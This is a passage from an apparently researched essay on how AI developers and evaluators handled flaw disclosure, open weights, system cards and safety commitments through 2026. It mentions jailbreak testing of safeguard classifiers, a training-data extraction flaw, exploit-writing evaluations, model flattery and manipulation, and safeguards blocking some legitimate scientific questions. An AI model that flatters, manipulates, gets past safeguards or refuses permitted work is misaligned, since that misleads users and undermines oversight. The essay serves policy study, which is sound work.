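The case for disclosure is strongest for the browser bug, because a patch can remove it completely and an attacker may well find it without help. Anthropic shortened its deadlines partly because attackers had become more likely to find bugs on their own.

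After releasing open weights, a developer can publish a corrected model, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Defenders have to protect the target instead, for example by patching the software the model could attack. Publishing weights is easiest to justify when an equivalent model is already available, since *a* is then close to zero, or when many defenders need a copy they can modify.

A restricted-access model is more like a website, because the developer can fix it for everybody by changing it on its own servers. The developer can also suspend a user or withdraw the model, although users keep whatever they have already got out of it. But outsiders have more trouble checking the fix. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users often cannot tell which version of a closed model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw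 once the developer has fixed it.

A developer that restricts access to its model can often correct a mistake and do better next time, so it can learn from early practice without doing much harm. If it releases the weights openly, it can't undo a serious mistake, even the first one.

### Who can act against a developer's wishes?

The disclosure rules in software security cover flaws in products that people already use. They never governed when Microsoft could release Windows. Their closest equivalent in AI is a rule for reporting flaws in a released model, where outsiders have similar power. Google researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately, waited 90 days and then published, as Cattell and colleagues recount.

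Before release, the developer usually builds the model, tests it and decides what to do with it. The researcher in the WardList example could examine the program without the vendor's help, but she could not test a model that exists only on a developer's servers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have since expanded their work with outside evaluators. But companies still choose who assesses them, the Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

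An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company he is assessing and fears he would lose both the job and future access if he criticized it. The story is satire, so it isn't evidence that evaluators have behaved this way. But the incentive is real, and someone who finds bugs in software she can install herself doesn't face it.

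More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for stronger protection in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as senior staff, to publish their findings subject only to temporary redactions, and to keep their funding after an unflattering result. Evaluators with those rights would have much of a bug finder's bargaining power. But companies that have promised access have not necessarily accepted the letter's terms.

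Regulators can set deadlines too. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to report some serious incidents within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but this deadline applies only after something has gone wrong. Developers can also volunteer information, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If OpenAI had left out a case, outsiders who didn't know about it could not have published it themselves.

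A deadline meant to encourage cautious AI releases would have to make developers wait, whereas Project Zero's deadline makes vendors repair flaws sooner. Threatening to publish a model's faults may discourage a hasty release, but publishing them after the release cannot recall the weights.

### Is the historical evidence representative?

In 2026, software security practices that lasted, such as coordinated disclosure, bug bounties and CVE, are much easier to find than one that people tried in 1993 and dropped in 1995. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) says that much of the security community's approach to openness lies in folklore and institutional memory, and that written records are "relatively sparse and scattered".

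Failed practices often leave no record, which can make practices seem more likely to last than they were. Suppose people started 20 practices in the 1990s, five lasted, and only three of the 15 failures left a trace. A historian would find eight practices and put the survival rate at 63% when it was really 25%. Nobody knows the true numbers. Some failures are well documented, such as Christey and Wysopal's disclosure standard and the Open Source Vulnerability Database, but standards and databases tend to leave documents behind even when they fail. This bias affects explanations of why a particular practice changed less, because those can compare the parts people kept with the parts they dropped.

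Some security practices in software began after serious harm. CERT, for example, was created in response to the Morris worm. Netscape's bounty for bugs in a test version of its browser and MITRE's CVE list of shared names for vulnerabilities began with lower stakes. But they are weak evidence that norms last, because bounties have worked more like prices than norms, and companies have little to gain by abandoning CVE identifiers. The history of disclosure is therefore better evidence that practices formed after real damage can survive worse damage than that practices formed in harmless cases can last when the stakes rise. It applies less directly to GPT-2's staged release, which did not follow an incident like the Morris worm.

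Software security also consists of thousands of fairly small decisions, and Project Zero's rule survived a few exceptions. But a single release of a sufficiently dangerous open-weights model could do harm that no later good conduct would repair. Breaking a rule 1% of the time would be a good record for bug reports, but it would be alarming for releases of such models. If ten developers each have one and each independently has a 1% chance of breaking a norm against publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

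Averages can also mislead, because people are most likely to make exceptions in unusual cases, as Project Zero did for Spectre and Meltdown. The software record is a better guide to ordinary AI releases, which developers make several times a year, than to one release that matters more than all the others.

### Adapting disclosure to AI flaws

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early comparison between flaws in ordinary software and in machine-learning systems. It found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It therefore expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, and recommended that people who disclose flaws tell users how to limit the damage instead of writing mainly for the vendor.

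People also disagree more about what counts as a flaw in AI than in other software. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message is hardly worth reporting, but a reliable way past the filter is. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. The developer would set these out in a model card, a public description of the model. If the developer rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data the finder could not see.

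A developer could avoid valid reports by promising very little in its card. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the card should cover any use that becomes common, even if the developer didn't intend it. In an earlier version, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell and Ghosh acknowledged that many models had no public card and that existing cards followed no common standard.

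In 2025, 34 authors proposed a fuller system, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report, including how often a model produces the bad output. Developers would offer good-faith researchers a safe harbour, and would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company, much as CERT does for software.

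Such a centre could be especially useful in AI because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so someone who reports it to only one developer leaves the rest exposed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models.

### What people had adopted by late 2026

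Longpre, Appel and others later built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and three accepted anonymous reports. But many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and the group found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors. The group judged AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

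The new tool can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases, and several organisations have committed to connecting to it. This provides part of what the proposed centre would do. But agreeing to receive reports does not commit an organisation to fix anything or to let the finder publish.

Companies also still decide which reports to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies and found that seven excluded some flaws because the model was behaving as expected, while eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact. Either reason can be fair, but these policies don't give the finder the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues wanted. Legal protection is patchy too. None of ten US state bills on advanced AI includes a safe harbour for security research done with AI, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean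 for Security Research* (2026).

### Borrowing the procedure without the conclusion

Hall and colleagues argue that AI researchers can still learn from how the security community handles disclosure. They say its preference for openness is a way to decide what to tell whom, and does not require publishing everything. They also see a parallel with software in AI companies' terms of service that discourage research, and in cases where researchers have had to remove findings at a developer's request. Software vendors were once similarly hostile to people who found flaws, and disclosure procedures grew out of those conflicts. This is compatible with Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because a rule to report privately first can be useful whether or not full publication later turns out to be wise.

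Transluce, a non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, adopted a disclosure deadline in August 2026. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing a security flaw in a publicly available AI system, unless it and the developer agree to a longer wait. The deadline covers ordinary security flaws and the most serious jailbreaks, if a feasible fix exists.

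For troubling behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first, because there may be no fix to wait for and the public may be safer knowing at once which products to avoid. Transluce may also withhold dangerous details about open-weights models that nobody can patch. These distinctions closely follow Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about whether a defence exists and who benefits from the knowledge. The Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, so other evaluators may adopt similar rules.

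Transluce's policy makes an exception for confidentiality agreements signed in return for privileged access. In bug bounties, many researchers give up their freedom to publish in exchange for money. AI evaluators may give up the same freedom just to see the model, and they are most likely to face that choice before a release, when their findings could still affect the release.

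## Which AI release practices survived competition between 2019 and 2025?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers about what their field should share. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. It went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Most (59%) supported a review before publication for work with some chance of doing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

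Respondents were more open to withholding weights than the mockery of OpenAI had suggested. But only 17% of those contacted replied, and people can approve of review in a survey without having to act on it.

### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. A year later it dropped the compulsory statement and moved the subject into a checklist, on which authors could answer that they had not discussed possible harms.

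Shevlane identifies several weaknesses in the statements. Authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics, and basic research can be far from any application. Conferences also had little control over when papers became public, because authors often posted them online during review. A reviewer who then spotted a danger could keep the paper out of the conference, but it would already be online.

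The conference kept its aim and openly changed its procedure, which counts as adaptation under the earlier definitions. But the new procedure is weak, because a checklist answer will seldom delay a paper, and neither the old procedure nor the new one governed whether authors could publish a model's weights.

### How developers stopped staging weights

Companies had more control over timing, but they also gave up releasing weights in stages. In August 2022 Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers, a step its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* called the "first stage" of the release. The company published the weights for everyone later that month, after they had leaked.

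Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. To prevent misuse, Meta allowed only non-commercial research and approved applicants case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported. In July Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, to the public for research and commercial use rather than tightening its vetting (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*).

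OpenAI didn't return to staged releases either. When it next published a language model's weights, in August 2025, it released the larger and smaller versions on the same day.

The leaks showed that the early stages of a release gave little protection, because any one approved researcher could make the weights public. Staged release also makes less commercial sense for a company that publishes weights to attract users, because it wants them to try its best model first.

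### GPT-3 and the sale of access

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. This cautious form of release let the company both watch for misuse and charge for each request, because every request passed through its own servers.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights: selling access would help pay for its research, smaller companies could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. It cited its concerns about GPT-2 and said that access to an open model "cannot be adjusted" if the model turns out to be harmful. Before a customer could launch an application, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how freely they could generate text and how the customer would deal with misuse. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

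OpenAI lost goodwill by withholding GPT-2's weights and earned nothing from it, but withholding GPT-3's weights made access to the model worth paying for. In the earlier inequality, a company that sells access has little to gain (G) by publishing its weights, so it will keep them private even if it thinks the model is harmless.

Admitting more users can raise revenue but makes misuse harder to control. In 2020 OpenAI approved applications one by one, but by 2024 it was offering free and cheap services to the general public. It could still watch for misuse. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies. This is a real advantage of restricted access, although OpenAI had a commercial interest in the open-weights policy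 it was commenting on.

The same document links GPT-2's staged release to GPT-3's API and then to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for gradually giving the public more capable systems and learning from how people use them. This is some evidence that the early practice influenced the later one, with each product now serving as a stage in the release of more capable systems. But in 2019 OpenAI could wait three months between versions without losing sales, while a company with paying customers and strong rivals loses money by waiting.

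### Open weights as a rival norm

Developers who published weights took their own approach to responsible release. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion allowed commercial use, restricted harmful uses and had to accompany every copy. The software included a filter for unwanted images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explained that users could adjust it. The company relied on users to behave well because it could not see what they did with their copies.

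Meta argued that limited access to large models kept researchers from understanding how they work and from reducing their bias and false statements. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that open weights help academics study models, let people run them on their own devices and encourage creative changes. It also listed business reasons for publishing weights, such as recruiting staff and attracting outside developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

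Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, thought any advantage from keeping a model closed would be short-lived. In an interview quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university, he said that his company's value lay in what its team had learned, and that "giving away is actually an additional honour". DeepSeek could afford to give its models away. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a hedge fund paid for all its work, and it had no plans to raise money.

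*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the main Chinese open language models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times by March 2026, compared with 723 million for the American ones. The Chinese total passed the American one in summer 2025. Downloads are a poor count of users, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a large company may download it once and serve millions of people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found a much smaller Chinese lead, with Chinese models receiving 17.1% of a recent year's downloads and American models 15.8%. Many of the remaining downloads were of models from international and online groups.

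A developer can no longer assume that other companies will withhold the weights of similar models, so the case for withholding them now applies mainly to models much more capable than any that people can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't release the weights of their most advanced models, which also protects their revenue.

### From model cards to system cards

Both sides adopted model cards. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, mostly at Google, had proposed in 2019 that developers publish a short document with each model, describing its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. GPT-3, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA all had one.

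System cards take more work to produce because they also cover safety tests. The March 2023 card for GPT-4 described how OpenAI had asked outside experts to look for dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to help people make weapons. The April 2025 card for the o3 and o4-mini models also explained a decision based on the tests. OpenAI reported that an internal safety group had reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached its "High" level of biological and chemical, cybersecurity or self-improvement capability.

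A card is more convincing if outsiders have done some of the testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only some companies allowed outside testing before release. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

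Open-weight models need tougher tests because users can retrain them and remove their safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI recommended that developers, before releasing weights, try the modifications a malicious user could plausibly make.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. On 2 April it said that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after the release.

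Google said it was "inaccurate" to claim the company had broken its commitments. It said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a "preview" and that a fuller report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the model card "meager" and saw a race to the bottom. He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, but acknowledged that it might have a new policy of publishing results only once all its users had access to the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

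A longer report came out in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust". They wanted the company to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among the groups that had tested the model, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

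OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model for which it had published a safety report.

OpenAI had a better excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report than Google had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on models more powerful than the existing frontier. GPT-4.1 arguably fell below that threshold, but Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly did not. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview did little for the public, who could already use it. Even a model below the frontier can be dangerous, especially if the company improves it in ways that nobody outside has examined.

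Both companies gave reasons, and critics demanded them, which suggests that the reporting norm still existed. Google has also kept publishing cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists some dated as late as July 2026. But the norm's terms became looser. A card that appears three weeks late cannot help anyone judge beforehand whether a release is wise, and it does not press the company to finish its tests first. Project Zero's rule for software flaws set a date that outsiders could check, but under the system card norm people could still dispute when a release had happened.

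### Did companies become more secretive?

Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about a leading model, such as its training data, its safety tests and how people use it.

| Year | Companies | Average score | Top score | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers gathered public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
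| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Many new indicators, and researchers gathered information on six companies |

The rise in 2024 came largely from companies publishing information at the researchers' request. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14.

Six companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 all scored lower in the second year. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Their average loss was 15.5 points, nearly as large as the fall in the overall average, so the addition of new companies does not explain the decline, though changes in the indicators might. The clearest evidence of real backsliding is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published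 the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, concern for reputation can sustain a disclosure norm, but it won't make companies disclose much more than their competitors do.

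### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 indicators and assesses each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every indicator as met or unmet. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases.

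The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies met it |
| Label or trace generated images and audio | 84% average among the 8 companies that make them |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% average, with 8 companies at zero |
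| Protect unreleased weights | 17% average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Share non-public safety information with government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it |

Every company reported its models' abilities, which is unsurprising because these reports are also advertising. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had acted. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September, but the first seven may already have been more careful when they signed.

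At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised to explain how they assessed risks and whether governments or other outsiders took part. They could omit details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to set limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. The agreement had no penalties for breaking these promises, so the main response to Google's late model card was public criticism.

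### Safety frameworks and the clause about rivals

Some companies had already written down such limits. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both policies required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium", and not to train one whose risk stayed "Critical".

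When OpenAI described this rule to the US government in March 2024, it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky, so the promise required little of it at the time beyond testing. The situation was much like GPT-2's, except that OpenAI now had a written rule that specified what would trigger it.

OpenAI revised the rule in April 2025, as competition was growing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. Critics objected to the clause, as Fortune (2025) reported, while some experts praised OpenAI for being open about its process.

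A sensible argument for the clause is that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by keeping burdensome safeguards on its own. The earlier game theory also suggests that a company that cooperates whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to cooperate. But weakening safeguards would punish the public along with the rival, and a rival in a hurry may welcome the threat as an excuse for weakening its own.

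The test of overall risk could also let the industry's safeguards weaken steadily even if every company passed it. Once one company has released a dangerous system, a second similar release may add only a little risk, and a third even less. In the same way, OpenAI could keep finding small differences between one version of GPT-2 and the next. Developers would notice this problem if they asked Shevlane and Dafoe's question, which is what decision they would want the whole field to make. OpenAI's clause covers only the risk that OpenAI itself would add, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

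A company can have the clause without using it, and the public announcement would at least let outsiders object if it did. A promise with this clause is still weaker than the earlier one, which did not depend on what competitors did.

### Which practices cost developers something?

Companies would probably have adopted some of these practices without worrying about safety. Selling access is good business, and describing a model's abilities helps sell it. Open weights helped companies that were trying to catch up or wanted outside developers to build on their work. Meta's behaviour fits this explanation. It began mixing open and proprietary releases, then recommitted to openness in August 2026, when its recent models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's interests explain that timing better than Zuckerberg's stated concern about concentrated power, though he may also believe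 what he says.

Safety testing and honest system cards take staff and time, and they give critics and regulators evidence to use against the company. Both survived to the end of 2025, but with gaps, delays and uneven detail. Companies kept them partly because journalists and lawmakers noticed when a report was missing, and partly because they needed some tests anyway to avoid selling an embarrassing product.

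The safety frameworks provide the best evidence that a promise made when it was easy to keep can still guide a company after it becomes difficult. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Both companies acted on categories they had written about two years earlier.

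The safeguards cost money and probably blocked some legitimate questions from scientists. But both companies could add them and still release their products, so in 2025 neither had to choose between following its framework and going ahead with an important launch.

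## What did developers do in 2026 when models could cause serious harm?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to about 50 organisations, for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls Mythos Preview the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release was delayed for fear of disrupting society. Anthropic seemed to have far more to lose by waiting than OpenAI had with GPT-2 in 2019. In the week of the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic said its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $14 billion in mid-February.

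### What Mythos Preview could do

Earlier models could find software flaws but rarely turned them into working attacks. Anthropic gave its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in one part of the Firefox browser, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. The test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have let a website take over anyone's computer. Still, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at writing exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

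The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The full attack took 32 steps and would have taken a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had finished it before. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

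Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure building attacks. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing also paid for much more searching.

### From 50 partners to the public

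Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them and about 40 other organisations up to $100 million in free use so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

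Anthropic planned to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests. It would first try the safeguards on a new Opus model that posed less risk, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). This was also a rehearsal, but it differed from GPT-2's because engineers can test whether a safeguard developed on a weak model works on a strong one, while nobody can test in advance whether a company's caution will carry over.

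On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners could use. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as an extension of ones already running on earlier models, so practice on weaker models did help. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, and found none. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

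On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, it declared its own safeguards ready. Outside groups had been testing them for weeks, so the first statement was probably too pessimistic when Anthropic published it, but anyone who relied on it had only a week to prepare for the change.

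Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. Understanding AI points out that Anthropic was short of computing power, that Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as Opus 4.6, and that keeping the model from competitors might protect Anthropic's lead. Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so its June release also fits this explanation. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had more confidence in its guardrails. Both accounts may be true. But a company that cannot serve a model to everyone gives up less by withholding it, so the gain from breaking the norm (G in the earlier inequality) was smaller than Anthropic's revenue suggests.

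Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both off for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

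### How competitors released their models

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies and researchers |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners at first |
| 1 September | Astra | Announced for release, with its strongest hacking tools restricted |
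| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users |

OpenAI responded to Glasswing within a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A local water utility could then get help that Anthropic was giving mainly to large organisations, though admitting more users also gives impostors more chances to get in.

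The two companies soon settled on similar arrangements, with a safeguarded model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic still divides its newest models this way, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows. Because a company can sell to both groups, this arrangement costs it much less than withholding a model altogether and is more likely to last.

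Some of the caution came at the government's request. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed but opposed making the arrangement the long-term default.

Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon. Companies also limit launches to manage demand, so Carbon's limited release is weak evidence that Google shared Anthropic's fears.

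None of these restrictions binds a developer that publishes its weights. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Some of the ability had already spread. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than building an attack on it. Anthropic's own cheaper models also caught up quickly. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on one test of simulated attacks, and by November Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. If the tasks stayed the same, restricting one model gave defenders only months to prepare.

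### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. The 2023 policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

The promise had been weakening for some time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an exception that began in a footnote. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic’s danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This resembles the clause about rivals that OpenAI adopted in 2025.

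Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting its policy. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards needed for stronger models, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic had met the existing requirements "at reasonable costs" and chose to rewrite the policy before it reached the harder ones. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

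This is discouraging for the rehearsal argument. Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required little sacrifice, kept it while the sacrifice was moderate, and withdrew it when it expected the sacrifice to become very large. Anthropic says the early rule improved its safeguards and encouraged other companies to write similar policies, but the rule did not commit the company to the sacrifice that had made the promise remarkable.

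According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund also disliked the policy change at first, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think an honest statement of limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also credit Anthropic with keeping all its existing safeguards.

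Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The earlier test for a changed commitment was whether the new version could still delay a release the company wants to make. A risk report can embarrass Anthropic, but the company may publish one that finds the danger too high and release the model anyway. The pause commitment therefore collapsed by that test, even though Anthropic replaced it and many people objected.

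Yet Anthropic then withheld a model, Mythos Preview, though no rule required it to. A footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The new policy had dropped its references to hacking, the ability that worried the company. So the best-known act of restraint in 2026 was a judgement Anthropic made at the time and was free to reverse.

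### OpenAI's pauses

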